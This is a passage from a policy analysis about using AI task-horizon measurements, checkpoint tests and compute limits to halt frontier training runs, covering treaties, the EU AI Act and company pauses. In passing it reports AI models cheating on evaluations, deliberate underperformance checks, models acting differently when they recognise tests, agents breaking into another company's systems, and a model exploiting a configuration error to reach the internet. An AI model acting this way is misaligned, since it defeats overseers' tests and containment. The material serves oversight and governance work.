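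Later studies found the same limits. Cheng and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve, which has a ceiling, to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter model, and then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. They also fitted a simpler curve on which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the simpler curve did better when the model was trained only on maths, while the curve with a ceiling did better when it was trained on maths and code.

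A regulator at step 200 could not have known which curve to trust. Predictions were reliable throughout for maths tests but much less reliable for coding and planning. The weaker predictions matter more for horizons because METR's tasks are mostly software work.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They collected 682 real training runs, showed forecasters the first 20% of each with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. The forecasters included 11 language models and eight other methods. A skill score of 0 means a forecast is no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means it is perfect.

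| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning loss | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning rewards | 0.43 | 0.13 |

At 0.43, the typical error is still 57% of the error from assuming no further change. No method reliably predicted which runs would later fail. A regulator would care more about runs that do unexpectedly well, but Zhao and colleagues give little reason to expect forecasters to foresee those either.

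In one study, showing related runs to a language model cut its errors in forecasting loss curves by 39%, but all methods lost most of their skill on runs with few logged points. An agreement could therefore improve these forecasts by requiring developers to log their runs in detail and share the logs of past runs with testers.

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, which uses two checkpoints to predict how a later model would answer. At each step of writing an answer, a model gives every possible next piece of text a score. The method assumes that these scores will keep changing at a constant rate, and it generates answers from the projected scores. Testers could in principle use it on long tasks. It averaged 46.7% on four maths and coding tests, while the model that had gone through the extra training averaged 44.8%. The prediction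 was close but slightly too high, which is the safer direction for a regulator.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) is more pessimistic. Its fitted laws were accurate in the game Craftax, but the best way to allocate compute did not follow one simple rule throughout training. The paper argues against expecting such scaling laws in every reinforcement learning environment.

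The evidence supports predicting scores on familiar tasks as reinforcement learning compute grows another two- to threefold. Nobody seems to have published the same check for task horizons. A regulator should therefore use a checkpoint to predict only as far as the next test.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Extrapolation is unreliable if a model can gain an ability between two tests with no earlier sign of it. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that this happens as models get larger. They collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 were almost useless at arithmetic, but versions with 13 billion parameters or more were much better.

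Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly came from how researchers scored the tasks. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for a nearly right answer. With partial credit for correct digits, GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose smoothly with model size.

Long agent tasks show how both sides can be right. If a task has 32 steps and the model completes each one with probability p, it finishes the task with probability p³². A 30% chance of finishing requires p of about 96.3%, and a 60% chance requires about 98.4%. So an improvement of two percentage points per step could explain the whole gap between the two Mythos checkpoints on The Last Ones. Real steps differ in difficulty, but this simple calculation predicts that the first checkpoint would complete 18 steps on average, fairly close to the 22 that AISI observed.

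Later research has moved from comparing models of different sizes to asking what reinforcement learning adds to one model, with mixed results. On easy chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that training made the model choose correct moves it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves the model had almost never chosen. They also cite Sun and colleagues, who in 2025 saw abrupt jumps on some problems and no progress on others.

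Results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that some abrupt gains might be visible in advance. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, their base model solved 3.8% of problems with one attempt at each and 34% with 1,024 attempts. After training on maths, the single-attempt rate rose to 9.9%. The base model could already solve many of the problems, but it rarely found the right approach on a given attempt. Testers who give a checkpoint hundreds of attempts per problem, instead of one, can therefore see what further training might make reliable.

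If abilities appear without warning, officials have to test often and should not extrapolate between tests. If the underlying skill grows smoothly, they can test less often, as long as they also track partial progress, such as steps completed. Partial progress is useful only for prediction, though, because the harm an agreement is meant to prevent comes from a completed attack or project. The chance of completion can rise quickly even when each step improves slowly.

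A horizon is somewhat protected from sudden jumps in a single skill because it averages over many tasks of different lengths. One new skill might let a model complete a few tasks it used to fail, but it would rarely do so for most of the suite at once.

### What limits checkpoint testing

Running the test itself takes little computing. A horizon test with 1,000 runs would use at most 2.5 billion tokens (pieces of text) if each run were limited to 2.5 million, as in AISI's shorter cyber tasks. In Cheng and colleagues' small academic training run, one step could generate up to 134 million tokens, so the whole test would equal about 19 steps. Longer tasks need more. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, or a billion for ten attempts, and the model's results were still improving at that limit.

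Staff time is harder to reduce because reviewers must check more suspicious runs when a model cheats more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, and its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Reinforcement learning can change how often a model cheats, so testers should set the scoring rules before the first checkpoint, or they could mistake a change in cheating for a change in ability.

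Testers could also use fewer tasks, because deciding whether a model is above a 50-hour trigger mostly requires tasks that take about 50 hours. A model with a horizon of exactly 50 hours succeeds on half of these tasks, and one with a 100-hour horizon succeeds on two thirds if β is 1. Telling the two apart still takes about 54 different tasks, if the testers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the difference. With the flatter curve, it takes about 145.

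Repeating the tasks in a small subset doesn't make up for having fewer tasks, because a model's attempts at the same task often have the same result. METR's suite also had too few long tasks at the start of 2026. A small subset can therefore give an early warning, but it can't replace the full test.

Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the launch candidates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published report. Requiring the developer's approval is workable for research, but a regulator can't let the company it regulates approve its findings.

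Access problems are partly staffing problems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises in 2026, one from February to March and one from August to October. A team inside the company for that long could test successive checkpoints without starting again each time. A government could also run the tests itself. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* notes that METR has released its testing platform, Hawk, for anyone to use, and that at least one government unit uses it.

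Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance in two partly trained snapshots of Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*.

### A schedule based on compute

A regulator could order a test every month, but a month adds far more to a run at the start than near the end. It makes more sense to test each time effective compute has grown by a fixed factor. If horizons rise with effective compute to the power γ, and the regulator wants the horizon to grow by at most a factor g between tests, the compute may grow by

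r = g^(1/γ)

If the horizon is allowed to grow 1.2 times between tests, Whitfill and colleagues' γ of 0.454 means testing each time compute has grown 1.5 times. On the cautious assumption that γ is 1, the horizon would grow 1.5 times between those tests.

Take a 90-day run with steady compute, a limit of 160 hours and tests that last two weeks while training continues. Counting back from the end in steps of 1.5 puts the tests on days 60, 40 and 27, with earlier ones on days 18 and 12. Officials act on the day each result arrives. To let the run continue, they need the model to stay within the limit until the next result, or until the end of the run:

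| Test starts | Result arrives | Next result, or end of run | Highest safe horizon, γ = 0.454 | Highest safe horizon, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 27 | Day 41 | Day 54 | 117 hours | 80 hours |
| Day 40 | Day 54 | Day 74 | 121 hours | 86 hours |
| Day 60 | Day 74 | Day 90 | 133 hours | 107 hours |

With a six-month delay, testing only finished models required a trigger of about 50 hours for the same limit. Testing checkpoints more than doubles that trigger if γ is 0.454. If officials took two weeks to decide after each result, the trigger for day 40 would fall from 121 hours to 112.

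Measurement error removes much of this gain. If testers can underestimate a horizon by a factor of two, all the figures halve, and those in the fourth column become 58, 61 and 67 hours. The run with four times the compute, for which the compute formula forecast 95 hours, should have a measured horizon of about 55 hours on day 27 and 66 on day 40. Officials who allowed for measurement error would therefore stop it on day 54, although it would probably have finished well below the limit. This developer would gain more from adding tasks of the right length than from faster tests.

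The schedule also fails if it counts only total compute. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning added less than 4% to R1-Zero's compute, so a rule based on 50% growth would trigger no test during that phase. The regulator should count reinforcement learning compute separately, with a test at the start of the phase and each time its compute doubles. Khatri et al. and Cheng et al. checked their predictions only up to about one doubling.

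In a 30-day reinforcement learning phase, the doublings before the end would fall around days 4, 8 and 15. A two-week test that starts on day 15 gives its result on day 29, one day before the run ends. So the developer would have to pause training to wait for the result, or the testers would have to become much faster.

Changes to the training method can lengthen horizons without adding compute. Khatri and colleagues raised the predicted ceiling of one training run from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. The developer should run an extra test after any such change. Between full tests, the developer could run a short automated set of tasks every few days, as Khatri and colleagues did every 100 steps, and call in the testers early if scores rise faster than expected from the last checkpoint.

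## What do existing rules and proposals use to stop a run in time?

No existing law or published proposal seems to stop a training run because of a task horizon. Most laws and proposals use training compute, because a developer can calculate it before the run starts. Some proposals also let officials stop a run if tests on a checkpoint show dangerous abilities. Draft treaties would give that power to an outside body, but in 2026 only the companies training the models held back or stopped large runs.

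### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, restrict research into better algorithms, and track AI chips to check compliance.

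Countries in the coalition must prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.

Under Article IV of the draft, a country must report a run in the middle band to an international body, the ISIA, before the run starts. The report includes all the training code and an estimate of the total compute. ISIA staff get supervised access to the training data, and the ISIA can refuse the run if that access is too limited. It also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run. If the ISIA doesn't respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead, but the ISIA can extend the deadline by giving notice.

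The ISIA can ask for checkpoints during the run. If its monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause to that run, or to a whole class of runs, until it thinks they are safe to continue.

The draft combines a compute limit, which officials can apply before a run starts, with a capability test, which they can apply only once there is a checkpoint to test. It leaves the details of monitoring to a future annex. That annex could define "worrisome" as a task horizon above a set length, and exceeding that length could then trigger the draft's pause order.

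The ISIA would have little time for such a test. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second and doing useful work 40% of the time, would reach 10^24 operations in 29 days. METR's procedure takes one to two weeks, a quarter to a half of that time.

In a large data center with 100,000 of the same chips, a developer would pass 10^24 in about seven hours. So officials can enforce the ban there only if they know the planned size of the run in advance or can continuously monitor what the chips are doing. A country that discovers a run above the limit must halt it, and the developer may resume only with the ISIA's approval.

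### Why MIRI chose those numbers

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that limits on capabilities would be better in principle, but that officials can enforce a compute limit before a dangerous model exists.

MIRI argues for caution because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. Its proposed compute limit is well below the frontier and a little below some near-frontier models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which MIRI estimates took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

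The limit is low partly because algorithms improve. MIRI expects the agreement to take one to two years to come into force, and it cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 in two years would match a run of about 9 × 10^24 today, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 used. MIRI thinks recent progress is much faster than that. At the 36-fold yearly rate that Whitfill and colleagues' formula implies for the latest horizon growth, the same run would match one of 3.6 × 10^25 after one year.

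For this reason, the draft also restricts research into algorithms. Developers of monitored runs would probably have to use algorithms that existed before the agreement, and monitors would flag anything newer.

The lower threshold, 10^22, is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident. But small runs are harder to police, since inspectors can notice 100,000 chips much more easily than 1,000. MIRI admits that officials probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the size at which the draft's monitoring begins. At full speed, such a cluster would take 730 days to reach 10^24 but about a week to reach 10^22.

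The draft has a separate limit of 10^23 operations for training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. The limit also covers models that existed before the agreement, which people may keep using and improving. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 3.75% of pretraining compute, which is roughly 1.5 × 10^23 operations if MIRI's estimate for R1 is right. Under the draft, a company could therefore do about two thirds as much reinforcement learning on its best existing model, and that model's horizon could keep growing unless the ISIA stepped in.

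Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would work technically if countries adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

### Treaties that rely on tests during training

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and proposes its own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty also sets a compute threshold, but developers may exceed it if they accept audits.

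The auditors would be government AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AISI. They would test each model above the threshold during development, at intervals they had approved, with access to the model's inner workings if needed. If they decided a model posed an unacceptable risk, the country where the developer was based would have to make sure development paused. Under MIRI's draft, one international body would make that decision instead.

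Scholefield and colleagues do not propose a number for the threshold, because they think the institutes are best placed to choose and revise it. The thresholds in the treaties they reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Two of the proposals allow larger runs only inside a single international laboratory.

One threshold in the review depends on a forecast. PauseAI, a campaign group, proposes a treaty that would regulate models above a compute threshold, as well as models that the treaty's officials expect to be more capable than GPT-4. Of the published proposals, this capability criterion is the closest to a trigger based on forecast horizons. PauseAI concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that the criterion may be hard to enforce.

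The review also covers a disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted a treaty with a limit of 10^21, would make developers show that a model is safe.

Who has the burden of proof matters for a horizon trigger because many results will be inconclusive. Suppose the limit is 160 hours and testers measure a checkpoint at 100 hours, with an error of up to a factor of two, so the real horizon could be from 50 to 200 hours. If officials have to prove that the model is over the limit, the run continues. If the developer has to prove that it is under the limit, the run stops until someone produces a better measurement.

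#### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. Nobody resumes until adequate safety measures are in place. The companies could do this voluntarily, by contract, through a shared auditor or because a law required it. Scholefield and colleagues note that such tests might cover long-horizon planning, so a task horizon would fit the scheme.

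Coordinated pausing partly solves the timing problem. Testing one company's finished model comes too late to keep that model under the limit, but the result can be used to stop competitors' runs that are still under way. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader's result would often arrive while the others were still training.

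Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments might license the development of frontier models as well as their release. They also suggested that developers should assess risks before training and avoid large jumps in ability from one generation to the next. Smaller jumps would let a regulator use a smaller warning margin.

### The law

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold or learning that the model will exceed it. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate their compute in advance.

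A developer knows before training starts if it has planned a run far above 10^25, so the Commission should hear about most frontier runs early. But the developer doesn't need permission and can keep training after it sends the notice. The Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn, but the Act doesn't expressly give it the power to halt training.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds testing during development. Signatories choose when to run lighter tests, based for example on time or training compute. This resembles a schedule of checkpoint tests, except that the developer sets the schedule and runs the tests.

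In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor vetoed a state bill that would initially have covered models trained with more than that many operations.

In September 2026, lawmakers proposed a far stricter bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). To enforce the ban in time, officials would need to know before a run finished whether it would produce a superintelligence. That is harder to predict than a task horizon, because no existing model provides a starting point for the trend.

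### What companies promised

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to retesting their models whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor, even in the middle of a training run. Anthropic's factor was four and OpenAI's was two. Under Whitfill and colleagues' slope, a horizon would grow about 1.9 times between Anthropic's tests and 1.4 times between OpenAI's. If horizons grew as fast as effective compute, they would grow four times and two times. A regulator who wanted to limit horizon growth to 1.2 times between tests would need to require much more frequent tests than Anthropic's.

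Anthropic also pledged to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have a safety case before continuing frontier reinforcement learning runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. Under this proposal, a run would stop unless the developer justified continuing it. Reinforcement learning is the right phase to check because it seems to account for much of the recent growth in horizons. But each company would presumably judge its own safety case unless a law appointed someone else.

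### Runs that companies held or stopped in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

The second pause came in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models while it strengthened its defenses. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

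OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of the restart on 23 October.

These pauses show that a developer can stop a frontier run partway through and restart it later, which any trigger that operates during training requires. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said that its September pause hurt it competitively. But 11 days is short compared with the pace of the field, since horizons that double every 3.6 months grow by about 7% in that time.

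The pauses are weaker evidence that a horizon trigger would work. Staff can recognise a break-in or an escape without measuring anything, so OpenAI could act quickly. A horizon result takes longer to get and is less certain, and a company with a deadline will find it easier to dispute. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the two nonprofits it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the nonprofits hadn't verified the fixes.

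#### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei announced the delay on 30 November.

If horizons double every 3.6 months, the next model's horizon would have been about 1.3 times longer on the same date without the six-week delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), citing the essay's notes, reports that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some of the delay. Amodei also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security wasn't good enough by January.

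Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't verify the delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A treaty would need better proof. Power use or chip activity could show that a large run hadn't started, but inspectors would have to be watching from the beginning.

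Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company won't use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies.

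Two weeks happens to be about as long as METR needs to measure a horizon. If a regulator made the end of the wait depend on the result, developers couldn't use a new model to speed up work on its successor until someone had measured the new model's horizon. The wait wouldn't prevent overshoot, because the model would already exist.

### Limits on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure and called for common limits based on it "and other measurements" (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

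The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main set of test data, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.7, so a first limit might be set just above that range.

Perplexity has advantages over a horizon for stopping a run in time. A developer can calculate it on any pretraining checkpoint, without an agent or a set of long tasks. Companies also use small experiments to predict the loss of a larger run before they start it. MIRI describes this method and warns that it assumes fixed algorithms and data, but a company that knows its own algorithms can come closer to meeting that assumption than someone forecasting the whole field.

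There may not be much time to agree on a limit. At the pace that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found for OpenAI since February 2026, a developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. At the pace before February, it would have taken almost three years.

Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki acknowledges. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task, and it misses gains from written reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in ability. Equal reductions in perplexity would then lengthen task horizons by increasing amounts, making later reductions more dangerous.

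Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. A naive comparison would therefore make Anthropic appear much closer to any fixed limit. The proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026), which cites Reuters.

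### Proposals and agreements since November 2026

Amodei announced the six-week delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also outlines a federal law. He proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

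His plan would have companies assess a model's risks before each training run, before internal use, and before release, according to UA.News. A regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. The assessment before training comes early enough to stop a run, but the ban on release comes too late. The speed limit would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, Tech Trenches reports. That is long enough to run a full horizon test and for officials to reach a decision, even if it is disputed.

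TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of these principles but doubts that they would bind anyone. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and he notes that companies already test their models before release, but those tests don't have much force. A task-horizon forecast in a risk assessment would have the same weakness if the developer wrote it.

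Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, followed Amodei a few hours later by calling for limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would need safeguards in place before crossing each threshold, Business Standard reports. Altman and Brockman also want common standards, so that companies that take time over safety don't lose out to faster rivals.

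Anthropic had made a similar point in June, when it suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development. The leading companies would all have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine.

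Governments have agreed on less than the companies have proposed. In the Paris Call of 9 November, developers including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI committed to providing ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. By the end of a later summit in Barbados, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The summit ended with a call for countries to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks.

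The Paris commitment could still be useful to a treaty, since a regulator can't stop a run without a reliable way to interrupt it. But there is no agreement yet on what would make a company interrupt a run.

The table compares the main rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | What trips it | When that is known | Who can stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, compute limit | Planned compute above 10^24 | Before the run | Each government, which must ban it |
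| MIRI's draft, monitored runs | Worrying abilities in a run of 10^22 to 10^24 | During the run, once officials have tested a checkpoint | The ISIA |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Unacceptable risk in a model above a compute threshold | During the run, after an audit | The developer's government, once safety institutes have judged the risk |
| Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing | A failed test for dangerous capabilities | After the test, often on a finished model | The developers, including competitors |
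| EU AI Act | Compute above 10^25 | Usually before the run | Nobody expressly; the Commission can restrict sale |
| EU Code of Practice | Test points that the developer has chosen | During the run | The developer |
| Companies' 2023 retesting rules | Effective compute up two- or fourfold | During the run | The developer |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model's unauthorised internet access | When staff noticed it | OpenAI |
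| Anthropic's six-week delay | Security and alignment below its own standard | Before the run | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | A risk assessment or audit | Before the run, for the first assessment | Unclear; a regulator could ban release |
| Pachocki's common limits | Perplexity and other measurements | During pretraining, with a forecast beforehand | The developers, with no verifier named |
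| Paris Call | No trigger named | Not applicable | The developer |

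## Does a horizon trigger need a compute limit beside it?

A horizon trigger needs a compute limit mainly for cases where test results are late, disputed or missing. A compute limit can't replace the trigger, because compute predicts horizons only loosely. The most useful limit would cap how far a run's compute may exceed that of the last model that testers measured, and would let the run pass the cap once a test showed that continuing was safe.

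### What a compute limit adds

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) say compute is practical to regulate because developers can measure it, officials can learn the amount early in a model's development, and outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is considerably better than other proposed measures as an initial filter for identifying models that need closer examination.

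MIRI adds that developers are less likely to cross a compute limit by accident. A model's horizon can turn out longer than its developer expected, but a developer is unlikely to use four times its planned compute without noticing.

An agreement with a horizon trigger would have to track compute even if it set no compute limit. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a developer can evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. A horizon trigger has the same weakness, since testers can't measure a model they don't know about. Inspectors who already count chips and runs could enforce a limit on run size with little extra work.

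A compute limit also stops a run if officials do nothing, whereas under a horizon trigger alone the run continues. The website Keep the Future Human proposes automating this limit with a chip that would perform only a licensed amount of training before its user needed new permission. It also describes training procedures that would produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute used.

### How a step limit bounds the horizon

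A step limit caps a run's compute at some multiple, r, of the compute used for the last measured model. If algorithms have improved by a factor a since that model, the power law of Whitfill and colleagues says that the new horizon can be at most

(r × a)^γ

times the old one. To keep the new horizon below a limit D when the last measured one was H, the largest safe step is

r = (D / H)^(1/γ) / a

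Five months of algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year makes a about 1.7. For a model with a 40-hour horizon and a 160-hour limit, the largest safe step is then 12.6 times the compute if γ is 0.454, the slope Whitfill and colleagues estimated. If γ is 1, a more cautious assumption under which horizons grow as fast as effective compute, the largest safe step is 2.4 times the compute.

The table shows the longest horizon that each step limit would allow. In the last column, algorithms' growth rate on a logarithmic scale is twice the assumed rate, so they improve about 12-fold a year and a is 2.8.

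| Step limit | γ = 0.454 | γ = 1 | γ = 1, algorithms twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same compute | 51 hours | 67 hours | 114 hours |
| 1.5 times | 61 hours | 101 hours | 170 hours |
| 2 times | 69 hours | 135 hours | 227 hours |
| 4 times | 95 hours | 270 hours | 454 hours |

A regulator should probably use the cautious slope of 1. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, a 3.6-month doubling time implies a slope of about 0.84. METR's fastest estimate, a doubling every 89 days since 2024, implies 1.03. A slope of 1 therefore isn't an extreme assumption, although if algorithms are improving faster than this, a smaller slope would fit the same growth.

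### Objections to pairing

#### Compute predicts horizons only loosely

A model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more, as GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 suggest. MIRI concedes this, citing Hooker's 2024 work on compute thresholds and other sources. Heim and Koessler also call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and say that compute alone should not determine which safety measures a model needs.

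But a step limit relies less on compute than a ban does. The horizon test determines whether a model is too capable, while compute determines only when the developer must stop for a test. The power law then has to hold only over the short range from one measured model to the next. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly recommends using a compute threshold to trigger further scrutiny, not as an end in itself.

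The compute used to run a finished model is a harder problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the risks of AI systems come partly from their scaffolding and from the computing power used to run them, neither of which a training limit covers. Testers would have to measure models at the largest compute budget a developer could plausibly afford, and retest them when that budget rose.

#### Better algorithms erode a fixed cap

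Horizons keep growing under a fixed cap on training compute because algorithms keep improving. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year and γ is 0.454, horizons would still double about every 15 months. If algorithms improve 36-fold a year, the rate required for the same formula to match recent growth, horizons would double every five months, faster than in METR's original trend.

MIRI admits that if governments adopted its proposed thresholds, they would be betting that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 operations using the algorithms and data that existed before the agreement.

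A compute cap can fall over time to offset better algorithms. It would have to halve every 6.6 months to offset algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year, and every 2.3 months to offset 36-fold progress. A cap that started at 10^26 operations would reach MIRI's 10^24 after 3.7 years at the slower rate and after 1.3 years at the faster one.

No government could confidently write that schedule into a treaty. A cap that fell too slowly would stop working, and one that fell too fast would catch ordinary models. For this reason, LawAI wants a mechanism for updating compute thresholds, though the Carnegie Endowment warns that a regulator with the power to revise its criteria may still struggle to do it well.

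A step limit largely avoids this problem because each measurement resets it. Measuring a 40-hour model captures the effect of every algorithm that went into it. Only algorithmic progress since then can go unnoticed, which is a factor of 1.7 or 2.8 over five months. The error in a fixed schedule, by contrast, builds up for as long as the treaty lasts.

A step limit alone does not stop progress. If each new model may use twice the compute of the last, then after ten steps a model could use about 1,000 times as much as the first. The horizon trigger has to set the end point, so both rules are needed.

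#### Small runs can build on large ones

A developer can improve an existing model with a small amount of extra training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would have raised the total by only about a third. A step limit of twice the total compute would have allowed about a 29-fold increase.

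The agreement therefore needs a separate step limit on reinforcement learning, like the separate ceiling in MIRI's draft. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how fast horizons grow with reinforcement learning compute, so the regulator would have to begin with small steps, such as a doubling, and adjust their size as results came in.

A compute limit also depends on how compute is counted. If a run starts from an old model or trains on a stronger model's answers, its total should include that model's compute. Otherwise, a developer could split one large run into several small ones. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) aims for rules that are practical, are hard to game, and do not discourage responsible risk management. A rule would fail the last aim if, for example, it counted compute spent on safety testing against a developer's allowance.

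#### A cap stops harmless runs

Many large runs would never produce a model with a dangerously long horizon. MIRI acknowledges that a threshold set too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table". In its draft, it invites exceptions for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

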